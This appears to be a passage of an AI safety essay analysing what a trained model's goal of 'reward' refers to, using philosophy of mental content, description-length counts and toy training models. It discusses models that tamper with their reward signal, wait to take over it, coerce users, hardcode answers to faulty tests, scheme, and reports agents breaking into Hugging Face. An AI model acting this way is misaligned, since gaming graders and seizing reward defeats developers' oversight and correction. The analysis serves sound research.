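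The essay's author replied that it wasn't, and that even the helpful coach could be a reward-seeker. The essay distinguishes taking actions that happen to earn high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it. It takes no position on whether a model that thinks about grading is thinking about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location. These correspond roughly to a verdict or approval, the weight update and the stored reward in the causal chain.

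Byrnes objected that this runs two distinctions together. One is whether the agent plans ahead. The other is whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as a part of the world that it can change. All four combinations are possible:

| | Grader treated as fixed | Grader treated as part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Waits until nobody can stop it, then forces the user to exercise | Waits until nobody can stop it, then takes over its reward signal |
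| Does not plan ahead | Stumbles on mild coercion, gets reinforced, and coerces more | Stumbles on a small change to its reward, gets reinforced, and makes larger ones |

The distinction between a fixed and a changeable grader applies to many of the candidate referents. A model whose goal is a rater's approval might predict what she would like to read, given her current standards, and write that. It might instead look for ways to change her standards or replace her with someone easier to please. Both models pursue approval, but only the second is inclined to tamper. The wording of a goal can hint at which kind of grader is meant. "The score the reward model would assign" suggests a fixed reward model, while "whatever number ends up in the variable" leaves the model free to change how the number gets there. An agent whose goal refers to a fixed grader can still be unsafe.

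### Flies, specks and retinas

Philosophers of mind have a similar problem with much simpler creatures. A frog will snap at almost anything small, dark and moving. When a fly goes past, light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and a signal in the frog's brain sets off the snap. That signal could represent the fly, a small dark speck or the pattern on the retina.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* distinguishes two problems about what a signal represents. The distality problem is how the signal can be about an object out in the world and not about something nearer, such as the retina. The "vertical" problem is which property the signal attributes to the object, such as being a fly, being food, or being small and dark. Reward raises both problems. Whether a model has in mind the verdict or the stored number is a distality problem, because the two are at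 different points along a chain. The vertical problem arises when we ask whether the model wants its program to be correct or to be the sort of program that passes these tests, since these are two properties of the same program.

According to many of the attempted answers, what a signal represents depends on what the mechanism behind it was selected to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a difficulty that Fred Dretske raised for this approach. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Their internal magnets have given a wrong indication if their job is to indicate where the low-oxygen sediment is, but a correct one if their job is to indicate the local direction of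 magnetic north. The difficulty is that selection for either job was also selection for the other.

Dretske's solution requires a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Garson, who defends it, gives the example of a kangaroo rat that recognises a rattlesnake by sight or sound and later learns to recognise its smell. No fixed list of sensory patterns triggers the rat's signal, so the signal must be about the snake. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, which leaves a finite list. Garson replies that the mechanism's function was to respond to whatever signs the animal happened to learn, not to the specific items on that list.

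Dretske's argument counts against the narrower referents when a model has many graders. If the model learns to recognise what earns reward from tests, then from rubrics, then from raters, its general concept is probably not about any one test suite. But under this argument the concept could still refer to any of the things that all the graders have in common: satisfying whatever grader is in use, getting a high stored reward or causing a favourable update.

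Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander would disagree about what the frog's signal represents. Millikan asks what had to be true for the signal to help the system that uses it. The frog's ancestors got fed only when there was food where they snapped, so on her account the signal represents frog food. Neander asks what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. It cannot detect nutrients, so evolution cannot have selected it for responding to them, and on her account the signal represents something small, dark and moving. She adds a test of means and ends to rule out the pattern on the retina as what the signal represents. The visual system responded to that pattern as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

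On Millikan's approach, thoughts about reward seem to refer to the update or the number used to compute it, because those thoughts were strengthened only when the update favoured them. Neander's approach favours something earlier in the chain, since the model may have been sensitive to signs of what a checker would accept but never had access to the stored number.

Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, raises a difficulty for the view that "my reward" refers to the weight update. Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu that come to enjoy the sight of red. Every morning they climb a hill to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The enjoyment of red spread only because it kept the kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the kimu's inner state represents the absence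 of snorf. Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. A similar theory of reward would have to accept that a model can represent the weight update while showing no interest in it whenever the update and a grader's approval don't occur together.

The comparison with perception is imperfect because the fly comes before the frog's signal, whereas reward comes after the model's thought about it. A wish for reward is more like a desire. David Papineau's theory is that a desire is for the effect that led past selection to favour it. This theory has a similar problem with distance, since people may want sex and not babies even if selection favoured the desire because it led to babies. A language model is also trained on many human texts that use the word "reward", and its concept of reward may get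 some of its meaning from them, which a theory designed for frog perception doesn't cover.

Philosophers still disagree about this even for perception. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, defends a rival to Dretske's solution against Garson's criticism. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that newer informational theories still pick out the wrong point in the causal chain as what a representation is about.

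### When the candidates agree

In the maze where the goal was the only red object, training selected equally for seeking the goal and seeking red things. Training likewise selects equally for trying to make the tests pass and trying to get a high stored reward, if the same answers are best for both on every training task and models with either aim would know this. Such training therefore can't determine which aim a model learns, but other influences may, such as how hard each concept is to represent and what the model had learned before.

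With many graders, some candidates for "my reward" favour different behaviour. A faulty test penalises models that care only about correct work, and a change in the graders' weights penalises models that care about a single grader. The later stages of the reward process are harder to separate, because a model rarely gets a chance to raise the stored reward without raising the combined score, or to affect the update except through the reward. Varied training may therefore rule out the earlier candidates but leave several later ones possible.

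A model's concept of reward may also have no precise referent. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* notes that people who disagree about whether a neuron represents prey, a flying insect or a black dot are still reluctant to say that its content is indeterminate. That reluctance seems less justified for a model's concept of reward, because a concept as vague as "doing well here" would have been enough in all the training where the possible referents coincided.

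The differences may appear only after training. Byrnes notes in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that there is no reinforcement-learning reward in deployment, except perhaps occasional user ratings and comparisons between versions. A model that wants its code to pass tests can carry on as before, but one that wants a high stored reward has nothing to aim at unless it thinks it might still be in training. Redwood Research distinguishes models that act on that possibility no matter how strong the evidence against it from models whose other motives take over as they become confident that training has ended. A model that wants influence has a reason to behave well enough to stay deployed.

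Even a clear difference in behaviour may come from a model's beliefs rather than its goal. Suppose a model that wants to do what its developers want gets a low reward for refusing to hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might teach it to want the test to pass or, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes, to believe that the developers wanted hardcoded answers. Both versions would hardcode the answer on the next faulty test. If the developers then convinced the model that they did not want this, the version with the false belief should stop, while the version that wants the test to pass would have no reason to.

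## What it costs to represent each kind of reward

When training can't distinguish between the things "my reward" could refer to, the outcome may depend on how simply a model can represent each of them. "Simple" can mean that it takes little information to spell out what the graders reward, or that it takes little to point to a concept the model already has. A composite reward takes a great deal of information to spell out, but it may take little to point to.

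### Spelling out and pointing

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger supposes, for the sake of analysis, that a model consists of its knowledge of the world, a procedure for working out how to achieve things, and a goal. Any model that does well on hard tasks needs much the same knowledge and procedure, so models differ in description length mainly because of their goals. A goal that spells out the developers' whole objective has to include every detail of it, while a goal of finding out what the objective is and then pursuing it needs only a pointer to the right part of the model's knowledge. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues call the relevant measure "description complexity given a good world model".

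Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and each takes 100 bits to state to a reader who already understands the words in it. One rubric then takes 1,000 bits, and a separate rubric for each of 10,000 prompts takes ten million. A reward model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each could add 16 billion. These figures are upper limits, because rubrics repeat one another and a network may compute something that has a much shorter description. Still, the total grows whenever developers add a grader that differs from the others, while "whatever the grader of this answer rewards" stays the same length.

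A short pointer is useless if it picks out the wrong thing. Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that finds its mother by following the first thing it sees. This rule is very short, but it fails for a duckling raised by people. "Whatever the test suite accepts" is also short, but it fails when the task is to write a condolence letter. Hubinger thinks gradient descent could take a long time to find a pointer that is right for every case in training, because each slightly wrong version performs somewhat worse. The relevant length is therefore that of the shortest pointer that works on all the training tasks, which can be much longer than the shortest pointer to anything connected with reward.

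### A count in bits

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a model has a million equally accessible concepts. Picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Suppose also that representing a phrase takes about 20 bits for each concept in it, ignoring the few bits needed to specify how the concepts fit together.

"The verdict of whatever scores this" combines three concepts: a verdict, a thing that scores, and the answer in question. It costs about 60 bits. The alternative is a list of graders, each with a condition for when it applies:

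- if the task is code, the test suite
- if it is mathematics, the reference answer
- if it is a research report, the rubric
- if it is a conversation, the reward model
- if it is a web search, the list of correct items

That takes ten pointers, or about 200 bits. If the model must also store a weight for each grader, chosen from 100 possible values, the five weights add about 33 bits.

Listing n graders without their weights takes 40n bits, so a list of two is already longer than the role description. Nemotron 3 Super trained in 21 environments, and a list with one grader for each would take about 840 bits. That list would still consist mostly of pointers. The entry for research reports names the rubric but doesn't state its criteria, which accounted for the millions of bits.

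"The verdict of whatever scores this" can be short because it describes the grader by its role, and the situation determines which grader has that role. Similarly, "the winner of tomorrow's race" picks out a particular horse, even if the person using the phrase knows nothing about horses.

### Shorter codes for familiar concepts

Some concepts are more accessible than others. An efficient code gives short names to the most common things, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. If a concept comes up with probability p, its ideal code length is −log₂ p bits. A concept that comes up once in 512 times needs 9 bits, and one that comes up once in about four million needs 22.

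The table compares three of the referents under three invented codes. The first assigns 20 bits to every concept. The second reflects everyday writing, in which people often approve or disapprove of things but seldom mention reinforcement learning. The third is for a hypothetical model trained at length on tasks with automatic checkers.

| Referent | Concepts combined | Equal codes | Everyday writing | Checked tasks |
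|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reward | reward in the technical sense, this answer | 20 + 20 = 40 | 22 + 6 = 28 | 16 + 6 = 22 |
| Grader's verdict | verdict, whatever scores, this answer | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 | 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| Rater's approval | approval, reader, this answer | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 | 9 + 7 + 6 = 22 | 12 + 10 + 6 = 28 |

Each referent takes the fewest bits to represent in one of the columns, although the referents are the same in every column. The result also depends on which concepts the model already has. If it has no single concept for the stored reward and must assemble "the number that the training software keeps for this answer" from four concepts, the stored reward takes 80 bits under equal codes and goes from needing the fewest bits to needing the most.

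There is some indirect evidence that familiarity affects how networks represent things. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how three language models store facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind of fact, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the model's internal state at the subject ("Miles Davis") to the state from which it predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then tested whether using the map to edit the subject's representation could make the model predict another musician's instrument. The success rate of these edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subjects and objects had appeared together in the pretraining text. The edits nearly always worked once the average number of co-occurrences passed a threshold of about 1,000 for one model, 2,000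 for another and 4,000 for the smallest. In the two models with saved checkpoints, this was true even early in pretraining.

This matters for pointers because the rest of a network can easily use a linear representation. In a simplified picture, a network whose internal state has 4,000 dimensions needs 4,000 numbers to read off any concept that lies along a single direction. A concept stored in a more complicated way would need more. But the thresholds are low, and the trillions of words of pretraining text probably contain far more than a few thousand discussions each of reward in reinforcement learning, approval and exam marks. If goals behave like the factual relations that Merullo and colleagues tested, greater familiarity may no longer help much with any of the three concepts. However, they didn't test goals, and a correlation across three models doesn't establish that frequency alone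 produces the effect.

### Which referents are cheap, and on which tasks

The stored reward has the advantage of being a single number for each graded answer, however many graders contributed to it. A member of Hubinger's audience asked whether this might make the reward signal easy to point to. Hubinger replied that it might, but that "reward signal" could mean several things, such as the mathematical value of the reward function or the state of some transistors. Hubinger also thought the signal was usually complex to specify in terms of the agent's environment, so the simplest target would more likely be something already prominent in the model's picture of the world, probably something to do with humans.

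The ambiguity about which stage counts as reward seems to be the smaller problem. The causal chain from the work done to influence on the deployed model has eight stages, and a model that already represents the chain needs only three more bits to choose one. The larger problem is that the stored reward is far removed from anything the model observes. To raise that number, a model has to predict what the graders will accept, so it needs a concept of their verdicts anyway, and the concept of the number is an addition to that.

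Carlsmith raises a difficulty for the view that reward is complex. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats minimising next-word prediction error as a goal simple enough to compete with the simplest possible long-term goals. Carlsmith doesn't see why this should be importantly simpler than reward on the episode, since both are numbers that the training software computes and doesn't show to the model. Carlsmith's puzzlement seems justified when there is a single grader. With many graders, however, a composite reward may use a different formula for each kind of task, while one formula gives the prediction error for every text. This makes the composite reward harder to spell out, though not necessarily harder to point to.

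Redwood Research argues that concepts such as reward, return and influence apply poorly to many situations outside training, and asks how a model that pursues reward would view having full control over the reward process. A pointer that specified how the concept applies in such cases would have to be longer. But training doesn't require a model to resolve them, so the pointer it learns may well be short and leave them undefined.

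By contrast, a model hardly needs to learn anything new to represent a reader's approval, because human writing is full of teachers, customers, parents and critics who like or dislike what someone has done. But nobody approves or disapproves when a program compares a number with a reference answer. A model could extend the goal to "the approval of the reader or, if a program checks the answer, passing the check". Under equal codes, the added condition and alternative bring the goal's length to about 100 bits. The model could instead aim to please whoever wrote the tests. That goal is short and applies to every test suite, but the person who wrote the tests would presumably not want the model to satisfy a faulty one.

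The concept of the grader's verdict fits every kind of grader because "verdict" describes what a grader does, not what it is made of. It is also fairly familiar, since people write constantly about exams, auditions, job applications and code reviews, often without knowing who will do the judging. These two advantages make it the strongest of the three candidates when different tasks have different graders.

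"The verdict" works less well as a target when several graders score the same answer. In the earlier coding example, the tests and the reward model favoured different answers, so there was no single verdict. "The overall verdict" would be a better target. It would take about 80 bits to represent, and the model would also need beliefs about how much each grader counts. The overall verdict still leaves out the KL penalty, which isn't anyone's judgment of the answer. So in a run that subtracts the penalty from the reward, the overall verdict and the stored reward are slightly different things.

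A vaguer goal could take fewer bits to represent than any of these. Redwood Research's broader category of reward-seekers includes models that pursue "a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task". Under equal codes, "doing well on this" takes about 40 bits. It is short partly because it leaves out whose standard the model should meet.

The later stages of the chain look complex when described in technical terms. For example, "the change that training will make to my weights because of this answer" combines at least four concepts. However, Redwood Research considers being selected, by reward or otherwise, a more natural goal than reward, and one that more kinds of training could produce. Human writing again provides a simpler version of the concept, since stories about people trying to keep their jobs or win elections are much more common than stories about gradient updates.

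### How much a few bits matter

Carlsmith gives two rough estimates suggesting that differences of this size are negligible. The first, for whole concepts, assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so doing without one would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity. Even this overstates the saving, since a capable model needs the concept anyway.

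The second estimate is for the size of a pointer to a concept. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, a pointer to any of them would need at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The 140-bit difference between the list of five graders and the role description would take 140 parameters.

Carlsmith also doubts that a more complex concept needs a longer pointer. Wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to represent than pleasure does. But once a model understands both, "go for that" is the same instruction for each. The pointers would differ in length if concepts were stored in a database with the simple ones first. If pleasure were at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355, their addresses would take about 4 and 17 bits. Carlsmith replies that someone would still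 have to explain why networks should store concepts in that order.

How much a 140-bit difference matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals are favoured because they leave more parameters free for other work, saving 140 parameters makes almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training arrives at a goal, a 140-bit advantage multiplies the odds by 2¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁴², and even the 6-bit gap between approval and the stored reward in the "everyday writing" column multiplies them by 64. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming something like this second relationship, but does not take it for granted.

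Training might overcome even enormous odds. In a toy calculation about a different comparison, Carlsmith supposes that schemers' goals outnumber others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and that each update can eliminate at least half of the remaining goals. Canceling the advantage would then take only 100 updates, and a large training run may involve more than a million.

But an update can weaken a goal only when pursuing that goal earns less reward than some alternative would. A model that pursues the list of five graders earns less on a task with a sixth, so the 140-bit gap is only one of several considerations in that case. Very few tasks give less reward to a model that pursues the overall verdict instead of the stored reward, so the six-bit gap between those two goals could affect the outcome more than the 140-bit gap.

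Simplicity also can't be the only thing that determines which goal a model learns. Carlsmith points out that if training selected only for the simplest possible goal, it might produce a model whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, even if every training task was about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe, and suggests that concepts may be easier to turn into goals if they were prominent in training. That would make both reward and the developers' intended goal more likely to be learned. Among the kinds of reward, it would seem to favour the verdict most, since a model's inputs sometimes contain evidence about a grader but hardly ever contain the stored reward.

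### The choice of language

All these counts presuppose a language. In the mathematical theory of description length, the usual response is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in the programming language U, and K_V(x) the length of the shortest in V. If both are general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

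|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because one can write an interpreter for V in U, put it in front of any V program, and run the result in U. The interpreter's length is a constant that doesn't depend on x. Carlsmith notes that people often ignore the choice of language for this reason, but says it is unclear when the constant matters.

The constant matters a great deal when we compare referents of "my reward". An interpreter might take 1,000 bits, whereas no two entries in the same column of the table differ by more than 20, so the theorem is compatible with any ranking of the three. Someone could even design a language around a favourite goal by giving that goal the code 0 and putting a 1 in front of the code for everything else. The favourite would then take one bit to describe, and every other description would grow by only one bit.

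Whether a verdict takes fewer bits to represent than approval may depend entirely on the language. The language matters less when comparing a growing list of unrelated graders with the fixed role description "whatever scores this". Suppose that the list takes 40n bits in one language, that no shorter rule would generate it, and that c is 1,000. In another language the list takes at least 40n − 1,000 bits, and the role description takes at most 1,060. With 52 or more graders, the list is therefore longer in both.

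Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which criticises the case for expecting schemers. If the language is efficient, meaning that it gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". So we can't judge by intuition that a goal is simple and conclude that training will probably produce it. Carlsmith also warns against this usage, which he calls "trivial simplicity".

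This objection partly applies to the "checked tasks" column, where the verdict gets a short code because the imaginary model often thinks about checkers. If "often thinks about" meant "often pursues", the reasoning would be circular. The two are different, since a chess player thinks constantly about the opponent's threats without wanting them to succeed. But then we need a further argument to show that thinking often about graders leads to a goal of satisfying them. An independent measure would help, such as how many parameters a trained network uses when it pursues approval and when it pursues a verdict.

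### Moving the complexity into beliefs

The 60-bit goal is short because it doesn't specify what any grader rewards. A model with this goal still has to work that out, so the details of the composite reward are in its beliefs instead of its goal. On a coding task, it has to infer that hidden tests will check the program and guess what they contain. On a research report, it has to guess the rubric's criteria.

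Whether the move saves any bits depends on whether the model would have had those beliefs anyway. Suppose that knowing which grader applies to which kind of task takes 200 bits, the same as the list did. If a model needs this knowledge only to pursue verdicts, the short goal takes 60 + 200 = 260 bits, compared with 200 for the list. If every capable model has the knowledge regardless, those 200 bits don't count in the comparison, and the short goal takes 140 fewer bits than the list.

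Hubinger assumes that capable models fully understand what the training process rewards, because they need to in order to do well in a sufficiently demanding environment. This is plausible for general facts, such as that hidden tests determine the reward on coding problems, but less so for the graders' peculiarities. A model that tries to write good reports doesn't need to know that a particular grading model gives long ones higher scores, so a reward-seeker that knows this may be carrying extra knowledge. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that discussions of simplicity have usually considered the goal alone, not the whole configuration of weights involved in pursuing it. These two measures differ most when the goal is short and the graders are complicated.

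Some of the beliefs can exist only in the model's temporary activations rather than in its weights because, as Hubinger points out, a model can work out what the training process rewards while it is doing a task. If a prompt says that the grader will check the citations, the weights need only the general ability to use that information. This takes more computation, because the model has to think about the grader on each task before deciding what to write.

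All of this assumes that a model's goal is separate from its beliefs, which Belrose and Pope deny. They argue that a network with a separate "goal slot" would have to keep information and flexibility that it doesn't need for its tasks, so training is unlikely to produce one. They also describe an imaginary hospital system that asks a language model for surgical plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. "Avoid lawsuits" is a very short objective, but we can predict little from it about what the system will do, because that depends on which plans the language model proposes and what the classifier has learned. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

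If Belrose and Pope are right, saying that a goal takes 60 bits to specify may not describe any identifiable part of a real network. Carlsmith, who uses the idea of pointers, also doubts that we should rely on it. The bit counts still show which descriptions get longer as developers add graders, but it is a further assumption that gradient descent favors the shorter ones.

Redwood Research describes a model whose complexity is nearly all in its beliefs. The model thinks of itself as a helpful assistant that follows instructions as the user intended, but training has distorted its beliefs until it thinks users want whatever will be rewarded. It would behave mostly like a reward-seeker, though correcting the belief might improve its behaviour, as with the model that wrongly thought its developers wanted hardcoded answers.

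Its goal, "what the user wants", takes two concepts, or about 40 bits under equal codes. An assistant with accurate beliefs about users has the same goal, so counting only the bits in the goal doesn't distinguish the two. They differ in how they expect users to react to a special case for a faulty test, or to a flattering report.

The distorted beliefs can be either a list or a pointer. The model might believe separately that users want long reports, hardcoded test results and praise, in which case the list grows with each grader that has a new flaw. Or it might have the single general belief that users want a good verdict from whatever scores the answer. That belief contains the same 60-bit description of the verdict that a reward-seeker would have as its goal, and linking it to what users want takes another 40 bits. With the 40 bits for the model's own goal, the total is about 140, so a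 model built from nothing would need fewer bits to pursue the verdict directly. But a model that has learned to be helpful already has the goal and the concepts of users and what they want, so it may need to add only the false belief.

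## When many graders produce one general concept and when they produce separate habits

Suppose one model tries to score well with whatever grades its answer, while another has a separate motive for each of the five graders listed earlier, such as one for test suites and another for reference answers. The second model has a bundle of habits, meaning a set of narrow motives that together earn high reward. On the five kinds of task those graders score, both models can write exactly the same answers and earn the same reward, so reward on those tasks can't show whether a model has a bundle of habits or a single general motive.

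*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues that a competent reward-seeker would look for creative new ways to score well as they became available, while a bundle of habits tuned to the training tasks would be unlikely to pursue strategies far outside those tasks.

### What favours a general motive

Turner conceded that varied training can strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, but strengthens a narrow skill only on the task that uses it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this with how language models learn to predict text. Training on a passage makes that passage more likely, but it also strengthens general rules that would have helped to predict it. Other passages strengthen the same rules, so the rules gain more overall. The comparison is limited because, as a reader of the essay pointed out, language models also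 memorise some passages word for word, and the share they memorise may rise as they get larger.

New tasks provide a stronger argument for one general concept. Suppose a model has learned a separate habit for each of five graders, and a sixth grader then scores its summaries by how many names they keep from the original text. None of the model's habits covers this. If the model can tell how the grader will score the summary, even a weak inclination to satisfy graders will sometimes lead it to include more names, and the update will then strengthen that inclination. The same can happen with each unfamiliar grader.

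This argument works only if the model knows what would score well, which is easier when the prompt describes the scoring than when a reward model has a hidden quirk. The argument also applies to motives other than seeking reward. According to the essay, scheming has the same advantage. A motive to do what the prompt asks would also have it wherever the grader rewards doing so.

### What favours a bundle of habits

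The same essay also explains how a bundle of separate motives could do just as well as one general concept. Developers may only ever use a few kinds of reward function, such as test cases and a fixed reward model. One motive for each kind would then be enough to earn the maximum reward, and training would never include an unfamiliar grader on which the bundle would fail.

Many more motives can be part of a bundle, because each has to correlate with reward only on a narrow set of tasks. Some need not be about results, such as a rule against special-casing tests whenever a certain warning appears in the prompt. Others may be general in principle but rarely matter. For example, a model might always want faulty tests to pass, but this affects its behaviour only when there is a faulty test. The essay also cites a model studied by Anthropic researchers that cared about reward hacking when it was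 coding but behaved well in chat.

Habits are also fast, since the model doesn't have to work out who is grading and what they reward. This advantage is limited, because a reward-seeker can use the same habits on familiar tasks and think about the grader only on unfamiliar ones.

Mallen, who co-wrote the essay, has since moved towards the bundle view. In reflections written after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Mallen admits neglecting bundles, partly because they are numerous and messy, which makes them harder to think about. Mallen now thinks that real models fall somewhere between a bundle and explicit reward-seeking, and that they care more about "score" than "reward", to the extent that they care about either.

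One of Mallen's reasons is cooperation between agents. A model with an exact representation of its own reward would distinguish cases where helping another agent raises that reward from cases where it doesn't, so training it to cooperate on some tasks shouldn't make it cooperative in general. Mallen thinks companies may nevertheless have trained agents in a way that produces a broad drive to cooperate, which would be a habit that continues even where cooperation is no longer rewarded.

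Experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also suggest an outcome between one general concept and separate habits. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their training environments carried the exploits over to other settings "in structured but limited ways". That is more transfer than separate habits would produce, but less than one would expect from a single motive that applied everywhere.

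### A race between two ways of scoring

*Physics of RL* turns the disagreement into a mathematical model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two classes, according to whether the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. Each environment then has three variables:

- p, the propensity to reason about reward, which is the share of attempts that do so
- s, the reward-seeking skill, which is the average reward of those attempts
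- h, the local skill, which is the average reward of the other attempts

The average reward over all attempts is

R = p s + (1 − p) h

All three variables stay between 0 and 1 because each is a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of an underlying parameter. For example, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let x and y be the parameters behind s and h. If training moves all three parameters in the direction that raises R fastest, then

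rate of change of z = a p(1 − p)(s − h)

rate of change of x = b p s(1 − s)

rate of change of y = c (1 − p) h(1 − h)

The "learnabilities" a, b and c set how quickly each quantity responds to training. In the top equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the habits do. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to its use.

In an invented example with a single environment, the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts and earns 0.6 when it does, compared with 0.2 when it doesn't. All three learnabilities are 1. Although reasoning about reward earns three times as much, it happens so rarely that training barely reinforces it. At the start, y rises 40 times as fast as z. By the time the local skill also earns 0.6, the model still reasons about reward in only about 1% of attempts.

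The essay describes two ways reward-seeking can win in a single environment. It can start with a higher skill while the habits learn slowly, or it can start with no advantage but learn quickly enough to soon pull ahead.

### How diversity makes up for a low starting propensity

With several environments, the model must also include transfer, which is how much a change in one environment carries over to the others. In the simplest version, all the environments are identical, and the same fraction of progress carries over between any two of them. The equations then keep the form they had for a single environment, but with larger learnabilities. If reasoning about reward transfers completely and habits don't transfer at all, having N environments multiplies a by N and leaves c unchanged.

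Continuing the example, the table gives the approximate number of environments needed for reward-seeking to make up half of all attempts before the habits catch up. It holds the reward-seeking skill at 0.6 and ignores the fact that the model learns habits more slowly as it uses them less.

| Starting propensity | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 21 |
| 1% | 58 |
| 0.1% | 545 |
| 0.01% | 5,400 |

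When the propensity is low, dividing it by ten multiplies the number of environments needed for reward-seeking by nearly ten. The essay reports the same kind of relationship. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates runs that end in reward-seeking from runs that don't. Enough diversity leads to reward-seeking, however unlikely it is at the start.

The essay also simulates up to 10,000 different environments as random points in an imaginary space, with less transfer between environments that are further apart. The relationship holds in three different arrangements of the points, with similar slopes. The absolute numbers mean little, because the author rescaled each arrangement to make them comparable.

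These results hold only if reward-seeking scores better than habits on average at the start and transfers at least as well as they do. Anyone who accepts both conditions has already accepted much of the case for a general motive. The model's main contribution is to relate the required diversity to the starting propensity.

### Counting graders instead of tasks

*Physics of RL* counts environments, but a thousand tasks may share one grader. Suppose that N tasks are divided equally among G graders, and that a habit transfers completely between tasks with the same grader but not at all between tasks with different graders. Training then reinforces each habit on N/G tasks and the general motive on all N, so the general motive has an advantage of a factor of G.

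On these assumptions, adding tasks favours a general motive only if the tasks bring new graders. A thousand tasks scored by one reward model favour it no more than one task does, because a habit of scoring well with that reward model works on all of them. The task counts in the table are therefore counts of graders. Nemotron 3 Super's 21 environments, with one grader each, would be just enough for a model that started at 3%, and far too few for one that started at 1%. Nobody has measured the real values, so these figures don't show what Nemotron learned.

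It is also unclear what counts as a separate grader. A developer might write a new rubric for each of 10,000 prompts, but if all of them reward thorough answers with accurate citations, one habit is enough to score well on most of them. *Rubric Dropout* randomly deletes criteria, which changes the grader every time, but a model that habitually meets every criterion still gets full marks. A general motive becomes more likely when a grader rewards something the model's existing habits don't provide.

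### Assumptions and missing costs

*Physics of RL* lists several simplifying assumptions: every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, transfers from different environments add up, and training covers all the environments in parallel. It also assumes that improving a habit does not improve the reward-seeking skill, although it notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if it did. The reward must also be something a capable model can infer.

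For a composite reward, the equations' most important simplification is to treat reward-seeking as a single quantity. This assumes that if a model learns to consider what hidden tests will check, it also becomes more likely to consider what a human rater would enjoy reading. Otherwise, reasoning about reward transfers poorly and diversity does little to encourage it. The equations therefore describe what happens if a model with many graders already has one concept of reward, but they can't explain how it comes to have one.

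Another problem, raised in a reader's comment, is that the equations include no penalty for using either strategy. Both s and h can rise to 1, at which point the skill gap is zero and the propensity stops changing. Now suppose that reasoning about the grader reduces the reward by a small amount k, perhaps because it makes the answer longer and there is a length penalty. The gap becomes s − k − h. Once both skills reach 1, the gap is −k, and further training gradually removes reward-seeking from every environment where the habits are complete. Only tasks that the habits handle badly would sustain it.

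The reader also saw that limited capacity could have the opposite effect. Separate skills for hundreds of environments take up capacity too, so if one general skill could achieve the same results using less, it should replace them, however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking depends on the local skill in each environment, the model needs capacity for both, and it would do better to keep improving the local skill. Both arguments seem sound, and which one applies depends on how much a reward-seeker can do without specialised skills. On hard mathematics problems, for example, knowing that a checker rewards the right answer does little to help find it.

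The same reader pointed out that being general doesn't make something reward-seeking, because arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward. Another comment questioned whether reward-seeking is easier to learn. Thinking about reward might lead a model to explore better strategies, but a narrow drive might make the best strategy for its own task easier to find.

### When the starting mixture decides

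A different toy model, which Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published in July 2026, concentrates on what a model is like before reinforcement learning begins. The model chooses among a few strategies. Strategy i has probability πᵢ, which depends on a parameter θᵢ, and earns an average reward of rᵢ. If r̄ is the average reward over all the strategies, training changes the parameter at the rate

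rate of change of θᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A strategy therefore gains more the further it scores above the average and the more often the model already uses it. When two strategies score equally well, the more common one gains more, so its lead grows.

Suppose a bundle of habits initially guides 30% of a model's attempts, reward-seeking guides 3%, and the other 67% fail. The bundle and reward-seeking both earn a reward of 1. By the time training has reduced failures to 1%, the bundle guides about 98.2% of attempts and reward-seeking about 0.8%, so the ratio between them has grown from 10 to about 128. Reward-seeking has become rarer even though no strategy earns more. If the starting shares had been reversed, reward-seeking would have taken over.

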